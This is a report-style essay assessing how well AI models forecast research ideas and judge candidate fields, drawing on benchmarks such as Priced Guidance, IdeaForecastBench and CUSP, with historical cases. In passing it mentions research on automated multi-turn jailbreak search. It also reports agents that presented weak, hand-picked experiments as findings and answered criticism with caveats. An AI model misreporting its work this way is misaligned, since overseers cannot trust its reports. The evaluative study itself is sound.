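Suppose the microbiologists' question narrowed a thousand possible research problems down to one. It then gave the system about ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers can single out one item among 2^10 = 1,024. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, devised a way to count hints like this. They take the central idea of a recent paper and measure how many bits of help a model needs to arrive at it:

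1. The model being tested, called the generator, writes a multiple-choice question about the unknown idea. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the probabilities add up to 1.
2. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper. It picks one of the offered answers and may pass on nothing else.
3. If the generator had given that answer probability p, the answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three.
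4. The generator takes the answer into account and writes another question, and so on until it submits an idea.
5. A judge model compares the idea with the summary. If it accepts the idea in only two of three readings, that adds −log₂ (2/3) = 0.58 bits. An idea that it never accepts has infinite cost.

K is the sum of these penalties. A generator that predicts the direction of research well gives high probabilities to the right answers, so its K is low.

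Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2015. Each block of a ResNet learns only what to add to its input, while a shortcut carries the input past the block unchanged. In their invented example, the generator first offers three research areas with probabilities: language processing (0.45), robotics (0.25) and computer vision (0.30). The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30 = 1.74 bits. Two more answers add 5.64 bits, and the generator then submits the right idea, giving a K of 7.38 bits.

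Without the guide, the generator could draw its answers at random, using the probabilities it stated. It would pick computer vision with probability 0.30 and both of the next two right answers with probability 2^(−5.64), or about 0.02. Its chance of following the whole path would be 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 2^(−7.38). If the judge always accepts the final idea, the generator would arrive at ResNet in at least 0.6 percent of attempts, or about once in 170.

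The general theorem is

P(success without guidance) ≥ E[2^(−K)] ≥ 2^(−E[K])

where E stands for the average over guided runs. The proof follows the example. Hold the generator's other random choices fixed, and the chance of drawing exactly the guide's answers is the product of their probabilities. Multiplying by the judge's acceptance rate gives 2^(−K). Other series of answers may also lead to the idea, and they can only raise the total, which is why the theorem has "at least" and not "equals".

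The second inequality matters when K varies a lot between runs. If K is 5 bits in half the runs and 15 bits in the other half, the average of 2^(−K) is about 1 in 64. The average K is 10 bits, which gives only 1 in 1,024. Both bounds are valid, but the second is much weaker because it gives too little weight to the runs with small K.

### Eighty-seven papers and some very small probabilities

For the real test, Wen and colleagues used 87 papers from 1 May to 6 September 2026, each the top paper of its day on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and vote for papers. They tested five generators, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An idea met the judge's "directional" standard if it had the right research direction and type of contribution. To meet the "essence" standard, it also needed the paper's central object and the principle that makes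 it work.

SkillNet, a development paper about a shared library of skills for AI agents, shows how much detail the stricter standard requires. Fable 5 (an earlier version, here acting as generator) had located the research area after 11.9 bits and proposed a reusable skill library after 32.8. After 48.2 bits, it met the directional standard by proposing a shared hub in which a language model checks contributions, but the proposal still lacked the structure that organises the skills and the relations between them. It included that structure at 62.0 bits and passed the stricter standard at 64.1, without mentioning that SkillNet builds some of its skills from GitHub repositories.

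The medians under the essence standard were as follows. The ensemble picks one of the first three models at random. This adds at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) and helps because different models do well on different papers.

| Generator | Median cost in bits | Chance without guidance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 8.8 × 10^(−22) |
| Opus 5 | 70.4 | 6.4 × 10^(−22) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 2.8 × 10^(−22) |
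| GLM 5.3 (open weights) | 102.4 | 1.5 × 10^(−31) |
| Ensemble of the first three | 55.8 | 1.6 × 10^(−17) |

For half the papers, then, the best single model was guaranteed at least a one in a billion trillion chance, and the ensemble at least one in about 60 quadrillion. Running a model that many times is impractical. The result looks more impressive when judged by how much help the models needed. Seventy bits is about the information in five words drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,000, and with that much help the best models recovered the essence of a typical leading paper.

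The true chances are probably higher, because the theorem counts only the paths that the guide took, and the guide sometimes picks a poor answer. Wen and colleagues also capped the spending on each run and call their design "likely far from optimal". For example, every generator had to begin by working through a fixed list of research topics and contribution types, with equal probability on every option. These choices accounted for about 15 of the 72 bits in Opus 5's successful runs, and the model could not use its knowledge of which topics were busy to reduce that number.

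A tiny probability is also weak evidence about the quality of a model's ideas. GLM 5.3 assigns a probability of about 10^(−345) to the exact wording of a typical summary, yet it can write good summaries because so many are possible. There are also many good research ideas, but the test accepts only one per paper. Wen and colleagues did not test people, and a strong researcher trying to guess what a rival laboratory would publish next month might also need many hints.

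It is less clear what it would prove if a model needed relatively few attempts to produce these ideas. A model that produces the right idea once in a million attempts is useful only if somebody can pick that idea out, and the test does not measure whether a model can identify which ideas work. The 87 papers were also all successful, at least with readers. If models produced ideas that led nowhere just as readily, the result would reflect familiarity with how machine learning papers usually go and little foresight. Running the same procedure on rejected or abandoned projects would help to settle this.

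The possibility that the models had memorized the papers is a smaller concern. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that a generator could recall from the title. The ensemble's costs also did not rise significantly over the four months, although a rise would be expected if the models had memorized the earlier papers.

### Counting matches with later papers

Priced Guidance starts from a paper and works back to the model, whereas *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model's ideas and looks for later papers that match them. In its test, IdeaForecastBench, a model reads a research community's recent papers and writes five ideas. Li, Tang and colleagues then check whether anyone published something similar over about the next three months. The test covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total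 of 624 episodes.

For every idea, software finds the ten most similar later papers, and a judge model scores each pair from 0 to 3 on each of problem, method and specificity. A match needs at least 5 points for problem and method together and at least 2 for specificity. In one example, the idea was an automated search for ways to "jailbreak" a model over several turns, with planned tactics. A paper whose attacking program reasoned about which of seven known attacks to use counted as a match, but a paper whose program discovered its own strategies did not.

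Li and colleagues report two judges separately, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. The best method under both was to have the model condense recent papers into a paragraph and forecast from that paragraph alone. With GPT-4.1 as the forecaster, this raised the share of episodes with at least one match from 49 to 76 percent under the first judge, compared with forecasting from recent abstracts. Results for this method (first judge / second judge) were:

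| Forecasting model | Episodes with a match | Ideas with a match | Breadth of ideas (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% / 82% | 30% / 32% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% / 97% | 53% / 56% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% / 97% | 55% / 61% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% / 50% | 17% / 14% | no rating |

Qwen2.5-7B is a small open model, so it is unlikely to understand the direction of research better than GPT-4.1. It may have scored so well because its forecasts were broad, as the last column shows. Li and colleagues had a model rate the breadth of forecasts without seeing any later papers, and it rated the Qwen2.5 forecasts as much broader. Across all the rated forecasts, the broadest group matched later papers 41 percent of the time and the most specific group 21 percent. A forecast as broad as "better retrieval for language models" will match new papers every month. The researchers could not work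 out how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from breadth. The lead persisted when they required a closer fit between paper and forecast, but this does not rule out breadth as the explanation, because a paper can fit a broad forecast very closely.

The matching is uncertain. In an earlier round, eight people judged whether pairs of ideas and papers matched, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second judge's results are also provisional, because some of its runs failed. None of the 21 configurations resubmitted recent papers as forecasts, which would be a useful baseline because research communities mostly continue what they were doing three months ago.

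If resemblance to later papers is a useful signal, developers can also train on it. Wang and colleagues trained models to write full proposals from a research question and up to five earlier papers. They compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers from the following year and scored it by its similarity to the closest one. They trained on machine learning conference papers from 2024 and tested on papers from 2025. Qwen2.5-14B improved the most, from 63.0 to 69.7 points out of 100.

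The question was the most valuable input. The untrained model scored 62.6 with the question and no earlier papers, but only 51.3 with the papers and no question. Wang and colleagues derived each question from a paper in the test year and removed details that would reveal the answer. But the question still shows which problem people will work on next year, and that is a good part of the forecast. Priced Guidance would penalize the model for using that hint.

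The same experiment included AI-Researcher, an earlier system that retrieves papers, generates several ideas, expands them and has a model rank the results. It scored 55.3, well below the 63.0 from a single plain request. Wang and colleagues point out that AI-Researcher was designed to produce open-ended ideas, not forecasts, so the lower score doesn't mean its ideas are bad. But a ranking stage can evidently make a system's ideas less like what researchers go on to do.

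Graduate students with reviewing experience also compared the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers. The model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. A coding agent then implemented two of the model's proposals. One, a new prompting method, raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17 percent. The other, a method for merging trained models, gave consistent improvements. Two selected examples are weak evidence about the other proposals, especially since other work has found that model-written ideas can seem less promising once someone implements them.

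### The argument that past text cannot yield new theories

Some scholars think that no amount of ranking or training can make a language model original. Felin and Holweg (2024) give the most developed version of this view in *Theory Is All You Need*. A language model learns which words tend to go together in past text and produces likely continuations, so its output reflects what the existing record supports. They argue that new knowledge often begins with a belief that the record does not support, a mismatch they call a data–belief asymmetry. People can hold such a belief because they have a causal theory of why it should be true. They use the theory to choose an experiment, which then produces new data.

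Felin and Holweg's main example is heavier-than-air flight. By the 1890s, many attempts had ended in crashes, and physicists as eminent as Lord Kelvin had no faith in it. The Wright brothers thought the unsolved problem was controlling the aircraft in the air. When the published figures for lift did not match their gliders' performance, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. Felin and Holweg think a model trained on everything in print in 1895 would have predicted failure, as Kelvin did.

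Prediction from past text can produce something new, because a likely continuation of a passage about an unsolved problem can be a sentence that nobody has written before. Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6 for leukaemia, where it had no earlier laboratory evidence, and gave a causal reason that oncologists found worth testing. In Priced Guidance, models given a few dozen bits of help reached the essence of papers they had apparently never seen.

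In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) raise a milder form of the objection, that models may reproduce conventional strategies. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up programme. Investors were at least as interested in the AI versions as in plans from entrepreneurs the programme had admitted. But investors can like a conventional plan, and the experiment did not show whether any of the businesses would have worked.

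A narrower version of Felin and Holweg's argument fits the evidence better. In Priced Guidance, missing concepts required far more bits of help than anything else, accounting for 44 of the 72 bits in Opus 5's successful runs. When none of the generator's suggested phrases was right, it could use bits to get the first two letters of the missing one. This happened in a fifth of the cases and accounted for 45 percent of the bits used on concepts. So the models could usually get close to an idea with little help, but often did not think of the concept that defined it. A system that works outward from familiar material would be expected to show roughly this pattern, although people might show it too.

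Felin and Holweg also describe models as they were in early 2024, when next-word prediction explained more of their behaviour. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same initial training on text and differ only in later training, but the median number of bits needed to reach the right direction on the development papers fell from 100.6 for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Some of that drop may come from playing the question game better, but text prediction alone evidently does not determine how much help a model needs.

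None of these tests is much use for judging the case that Felin and Holweg care about most, an idea that the evidence and most experts are against. IdeaForecastBench and Wang's score give credit only when other researchers publish something similar within months or a year. If IdeaForecastBench had been run in 1895, it would probably have rewarded proposals for better airships and given the Wrights' idea no credit. Models already tend to favour popular topics, and training on such a score could make this worse, because it would reward them for proposing what other researchers are about to publish.

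In the Co-Scientist projects, scientists ran the experiments that followed a proposal. They did the work that Felin and Holweg reserve for people, acting on a belief and creating new data. They needed only enough confidence in KIRA6 to pay for a few plates of cells. A system can therefore be useful without any capacity for conviction when tests are cheap. But a candidate field that needs a decade of funding before its first clear result also needs somebody to believe in it, and a ranked list of hypotheses won't supply that belief.

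### From single papers to whole fields

All of this evidence concerns single hypotheses or papers. The tests against later research cover only machine learning, where a team can often try an idea within weeks and publish it within months. A new technical field often takes a decade or more to form. A system could be good at predicting next month's papers and still miss every new field, because most papers extend existing work.

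A test could reuse the Priced Guidance procedure with whole fields as targets. For CRISPR, the generator would have to propose using it for gene editing, and perhaps also propose the main applications. Today's models were trained on thousands of papers about CRISPR, so the test needs a model trained only on text from before 2012. Such a model would have far less training data than current ones, which might explain a poor result. CUSP, a benchmark of scientific milestones, has targets closer to this scale, but it tests whether models can forecast specified events, not whether they can propose the field themselves.

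The list of targets should come from a fixed rule, such as a threshold for later growth in publications, so that nobody can pick fields that suit the system. It should also include proposed fields that attracted serious attention but came to nothing. If a model proposes those as easily as the fields that succeeded, it is good at inventing plausible fields, but someone else will have to find out which are possible.

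Vague proposals would be an even bigger problem than in IdeaForecastBench. For example, "engineering living cells" would match much of modern biotechnology. Each proposal should name the capability, the mechanism and at least one thing people could do that they cannot do now. A rater who has not seen the later record should score each proposal for precision. People would also have to agree on what counts as a match before a judge model is used to decide matches. The model's proposals should be compared with proposals from experts who have the same literature, and with a simple list of that year's fastest-growing topics.

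Even then, the sample would be small. If the rule produces 20 new fields from one decade and a system anticipates four, its hit rate is 20 percent, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A sample that size could distinguish a useful system from one that finds nothing, but it could hardly rank two useful systems.

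## Judging whether a candidate field is feasible and when it could arrive

Language models can propose candidate fields far faster than people can investigate them. Many of the proposals will be impossible and others will be decades away, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve an experiment. It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least:

1. Find out whether the field would break a known physical limit.
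2. List the components it needs and find out which of them somebody has already shown to work.
3. Identify the hardest step that nobody has shown.
4. Design the cheapest experiment that would settle whether that step is possible.

### The four checks in practice

Many physical limits can be checked with a calculator. In 2016 crowdfunding backers pledged nearly $900,000 for Triton, a mouthpiece that was supposed to let swimmers breathe oxygen from the water. A resting adult uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and a litre of seawater holds about 5 millilitres. The mouthpiece would have had to extract all the oxygen from 50 litres of water every minute, which is more water than any device that fits in the mouth can move. Somebody swimming hard would have needed several times as much.

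Atomically precise manufacturing, the candidate field from Forethought's passage, is a harder case. Living cells show that the general idea is physically possible. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to work among single atoms and would stick to them. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, replied that enzymes hold reactive molecules in place without fingers. But enzymes mostly work in water and make soft biological materials, while Drexler also wanted to build hard, diamond-like ones. Whoever checks feasibility has to specify which version they mean, because evidence for one may not apply to the other.

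The list of components should record the conditions and scale of each demonstration. In 1989 physicists at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. This showed that a machine can position single atoms, but the atoms lay loosely on a metal surface close to absolute zero. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so one tip placing an atom every second would take more than a million billion years to assemble a gram. A factory would need a vast number of tips working at once, or parts that assemble themselves.

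The hardest missing step is thus fairly clearly placing reactive molecules quickly and almost without error. If each placement succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a structure of 1,000 atoms comes out perfect in 37 percent of attempts, and one of 10,000 atoms about once in 22,000. The cheapest useful experiment would be to build a structure of a few hundred atoms and count the mistakes. Starting with a part they already know how to make, as people are often tempted to do, produces visible progress but doesn't reduce the main uncertainty.

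An experiment is decisive only if its result could change somebody's mind. Suppose the hardest step has a 20 percent chance of being possible, and the experiment gives a positive result 5 percent of the time when the step is impossible. If it gives a positive result 90 percent of the time when the step is possible, a negative result lowers the chance from 20 percent to less than 3 percent. If it does so only 10 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to 19 percent, which is too small a change to justify the expense.

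Estimating a date requires the same breakdown into steps. If a field needs two independent advances and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, the chance that both arrive by then is 25 percent. For some candidates, no single date makes sense. If a field needs three independent steps with 70, 60 and 50 percent chances of ever succeeding, it has a 21 percent chance of ever existing, so there is no year by which it will probably have arrived. A useful estimate gives probabilities for several years and a probability that the field never arrives.

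A language model can do this arithmetic and search for earlier demonstrations. Researchers need to test whether it can also judge which missing steps people will solve, and how soon.

### What CUSP found

CUSP, the May 2026 benchmark of scientific milestones, is a large test of this kind of judgement. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific events into 17,429 questions and put them to six models. The events span eight disciplines and date from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest are popular AI papers and new records on AI benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the abstracts, and Grok-3 removed faulty ones.

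A paper from December 2025 shows how the questions work. It reported drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine and made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice, without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. From this paper came several questions:

- A yes/no question asked whether somebody would show this by December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered no, which was wrong.
- A second yes/no question altered the claim, so that the drugs did not improve pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered yes, which also counted as wrong.
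- A multiple-choice question offered four mechanisms that might solve the problem. GPT-5.4 picked the wrong one.
- A date question asked when the result would appear. GPT-5.4 guessed November 2029, almost four years late.
- An open question asked for a method that could solve the problem.

GPT-5.4 usually did better than this on the mechanism. The results for events after each model's knowledge cutoff were:

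| Model | Right mechanism (chance 25%) | Yes/no questions right | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 25.6 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4.9 months late |

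Answering no to every yes/no question would have been correct 57 percent of the time, more often than any of the models. The models were also overconfident. On these questions, GPT-5.4's average confidence was 70 percent, but it got only about half of them right.

The mechanism result is impressive, and memory explains little of it, since GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent on events from before its cutoff. But the question makes the task much easier by implying that the problem gets solved and listing the successful approach among four options. Nobody has such a list for a candidate field. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.0 out of 10, and only 3.3 for how closely its proposals resembled the method that worked. A judge model gave these scores, and its agreement with human experts on 60 answers was weak, with a correlation of 0.34.

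Wu and colleagues got mixed results when they let GPT-5.4 search the web for material from before its cutoff, then asked it about later events. Its score fell from 53 to 49 percent on yes/no questions and from 82 to 77 percent on mechanisms. The dates it predicted and the methods it proposed on its own improved slightly. The test used only 123 events, so the drops may be due to chance.

Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, have appeared since and may well score higher. In CUSP, the share of mechanisms that OpenAI's models identified rose from 53 percent with GPT-4o to 79 percent with GPT-5.4, but accuracy on yes/no questions did not rise.

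### Does CUSP measure feasibility?

The test's design makes it risky to conclude that models capture how science works but cannot predict what will happen. The yes/no questions are the weakest part of the test.

The 57 percent for always answering no is an accident of the question set. Of the 6,411 yes/no questions, 3,656 contain altered claims, where the right answer is no. If real and altered claims counted equally, always answering no would score 50 percent and GPT-5.4 would score 51.6. It is more informative to look at how often each model said yes:

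| Model | Yes to real claims | Yes to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.2% | 90.8% |

The models tended to answer very differently, but none could distinguish the two kinds of claim, and four rated the altered claims slightly more likely. One possible reason is that leading journals favor surprising results, and an alteration can make a result less surprising, as it did with the opioid drugs.

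The altered claims are also a poor substitute for failures. A feasibility test needs advances that people seriously expected but that never came, and CUSP has none. For example, one paper concluded that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms matter more than the effect of the oxide underneath. The altered question restricts this to particles smaller than 2 nanometres. CUSP counts "no" as correct because the abstract doesn't support the narrower claim, but nobody checked whether that claim is false.

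Accuracy on the yes/no questions hardly depends on whether a model could have read about the event. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3 percent on events from before its cutoff and 49.1 percent on later ones. On the later events, unrestricted web search raised its score for dates from 0.24 to 0.75 out of 1, so the model was evidently finding the papers. But its yes/no accuracy rose only from 53 to 55 percent, even though a forecasting question should become easy once the answer is available. Over all events, the best of the four models tested with open search reached 78 percent, so the questions can be answered, but they depend heavily on noticing small changes in wording.

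The dates have a different problem, because every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, and that alone makes forecasts look late. If 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2034, a sensible forecaster guesses around 2030, the middle of the range, for all of them. A tester who collects the advances that have arrived by the end of 2025 finds about ten, and the forecaster seems about five years late on each. The sample doesn't yet include the advances that will arrive in 2034, for which the same guess is years too early.

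Wu and colleagues also report that guessing the average date of the events every time would have beaten every model. On the events after GPT-5.4's cutoff, that guess scores 0.857, compared with 0.270 for the model. But those events all fall within about seven months, and a forecaster could not have known the window was so narrow. LLaMA 3.3 got the best date score of the six models, apparently because it tends to guess mid-2025, close to the middle of the whole period.

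There is a little evidence that the models predict progress too late on questions whose answers are not yet known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6 percent, and the models predicted when it would reach 83 percent. The score reached that level in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one example, and the first questions to be settled are naturally those where progress was quick.

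People did better than GPT-4o when both received the same background material on 100 AI advances. They answered 73 percent of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, and chose the right mechanism 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent. However, they took the test after many of the advances had happened. Although they were told to skip any they recognised, vague memories of news coverage could still have helped them. GPT-4o was also far from the best model in the study.

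### How well people have forecast technology

Longer-range human forecasts give another yardstick. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list included widespread business use of computers, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In 2002 Richard Albright published the results of a panel's review of the whole list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those for computers and communications.

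In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti similarly assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They found the forecasts fairly accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those with physical effects. The two studies suggest that forecasters should be more cautious about new materials, machines and medicines than about new software. The studies' results can't be compared directly with CUSP, because the forecasters chose what to predict and some of their forecasts were so vague that they were unlikely to be wrong.

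Both studies graded the misses as well as the hits. In *What happened next* (2026), the scientific publisher Frontiers reviews the Top 10 Emerging Technologies lists that it produces with the World Economic Forum, and describes five entries that have done well. The lists from 2023 to 2025 contain 30 entries, so the article is consistent with any success rate from 17 percent, if the other 25 came to nothing, to 100 percent, if they all flourished. It also gives no rule for what counts as success.

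Some of the successes weren't predictions either. The evidence for animal organ transplants begins with a pig kidney that surgeons transplanted in March 2024, three months before the list that included them came out. Ontario approved its small modular reactor in May 2025, a month before such reactors were listed. The EU adopted its rule on marking AI-generated content in 2024, and watermarking joined the list in 2025. A list can be useful for drawing attention to developments already under way, but these cases aren't evidence that the people who compile it can predict them.

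### Is it easier to choose between options?

Models have done much better when they only had to compare options. The University of Michigan's prediction contest, discussed earlier as a case of AI judging start-ups better than people, is the best example because nobody knew the answers when it took place. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave models and people the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words, of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs, and the researchers posted the predictions in a public archive before the campaigns closed.

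Each of 19 models compared every pair of 30 projects in both orders, predicting which would raise more money. Each model made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any technology.

The researchers measured how well each ranking matched the money raised, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put 79 percent of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and got 67 percent of pairs right, although the paper elsewhere gives this figure as roughly 60 percent. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the score to 0.67.

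The advantage over the managers is clear but less certain over the best investor (p = 0.063), and comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people biases the result towards the models. A repeat with 26 other projects and no human participants gave somewhat lower scores, and several of the same models ranked near the top.

The result changes when rankings are judged by how much money their top five picks raised. The five most successful projects raised about 88 percent of all the money, so an investor mainly needs to find those. The managers' top five picks raised 85 percent of the possible maximum, about as good as the leading models, while the best investor's picks raised 50 percent. Candidate fields are probably similar, with a few mattering far more than the rest. A system could rank the minor fields perfectly and have a good correlation, but it would be of little use if it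 missed the one important field.

The models predicted popularity with backers. A perfect forecaster of that would have ranked Triton highly in 2016, because it raised nearly $900,000, more than any of the 30 projects did. According to the University of Michigan, Csaszar also says he is not claiming a victory like the one over Kasparov in chess.

Predicting which of two research ideas will work better is closer to judging feasibility. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which record how well each method performs on a benchmark. A model reads the benchmark's goal and descriptions of two methods, without their results, and predicts which performs better. GPT-5 got 61.1 percent right. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, got 77.1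 percent right after training on such pairs.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose between hundreds of AI-generated ideas. But the task is easier than real selection in at least two ways. Each method had already worked well enough to be published, and the descriptions come from finished papers, after the researchers had fixed whatever went wrong. The main test also draws on the same years as the training data, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning in that period. Mule and colleagues made a second test from papers in other fields, dated 2024 onwards, and report that the skill carries over.

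Comparing could be easier because two projects share many unknowns, such as the state of the economy, which largely cancel out when a forecaster only has to say which project will do better. The forecaster also doesn't need the base rate. But none of these experiments gave the same models the same items as both comparisons and yes/no questions. A tester could do this with CUSP by showing a model each real claim next to its altered version and asking which is more likely. If models did much better that way, the yes/no format would explain part of their poor results on those questions.

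Even a perfect ranking of candidate fields doesn't show whether any of them will work. In the Elo system that Co-Scientist uses, the chance that one hypothesis beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave those chances unchanged, so the results don't show how good the hypotheses are overall, and a contest among ten impossible fields would still produce a winner. A ranking is enough for a funder who has decided to support three of twenty proposals, but an official deciding whether to prepare for a field at all needs the probability that it will work.

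One way to turn a candidate's rank into a probability is to rank it alongside old proposals with known outcomes. If one in five of the old proposals ranked near it succeeded, 20 percent is a reasonable starting estimate. The model must not recognise the old proposals, though, which is hard to ensure when its training data includes their outcomes.

### What happens when somebody tries the idea

All of these judgements come from reading descriptions. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such judgements by having people carry out the ideas. In an earlier study, experts had read research ideas about language models and rated those from an AI system higher than those from human experts. The new study randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. The AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19.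 Each researcher carried out the assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
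| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas on any measure, and their scores fell significantly more. They ended up scoring slightly lower, but with 43 ideas that difference could be chance. It looks significant only if the 181 reviews are treated as independent, although each paper received four or five of them. The researchers with AI ideas also spent 19 fewer hours on them on average, which may have lowered the scores.

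For anyone assessing candidate fields, the most worrying result is that scores from before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The experts knew the subject and had read every idea carefully, yet their ratings were a poor guide to which projects would turn out well. A judge model trained to imitate such ratings would have the same weakness. Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may produce better ideas, but those ideas would be no easier to assess on paper.

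Agents could help if they ran the experiments themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit to write a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Because people supplied the questions, the study tested the agents' ability to carry out research, not to propose it.

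The two agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. They had spent less than half of their model budget when they stopped. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

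Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

These failures matter most for the last of the four checks, the cheap decisive experiment. Suppose a new method raises a success rate from 50 to 60 percent, and an agent tries the old and new methods on 20 cases each. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the agent will miss the improvement about nine times in ten. Such an agent could quickly reject good candidate fields and produce a tidy report on each. Before rejecting a field because of such a result, people should ask how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

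## Tracing the strategic consequences

Knowing that a candidate field is feasible leaves open who would use it, what they would use it for and how everybody else would respond. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham worked this out for a weapon that nobody had until 1945. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb was probably possible. They wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss its strategic value, then listed several conclusions that seemed certain to them anyway:

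- No structure could withstand the explosion, and no shelter would protect people on a large scale.
- Wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.
- The underlying theory was public, so Germany might already be building a bomb. Britain could look for clues in German purchases of uranium and in the whereabouts of a leading German chemist.
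- The best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, because it would be too late to start after Germany had succeeded.

They also asked officials to keep the memorandum secret, in case a rumour gave German scientists the idea.

### An error that changed little

Frisch and Peierls identified one uncertain quantity, the minimum amount of uranium a bomb would need, and proposed a small experiment to settle it. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their estimate was far too low, but that their analysis was sound and their predictions about the Cold War were prescient. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, the British physicists who took the work further, estimated that a bomb would need roughly twenty times as much uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls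 Memorandum*, the committee still expected the bomb to fit into existing aircraft and to be ready in about two years.

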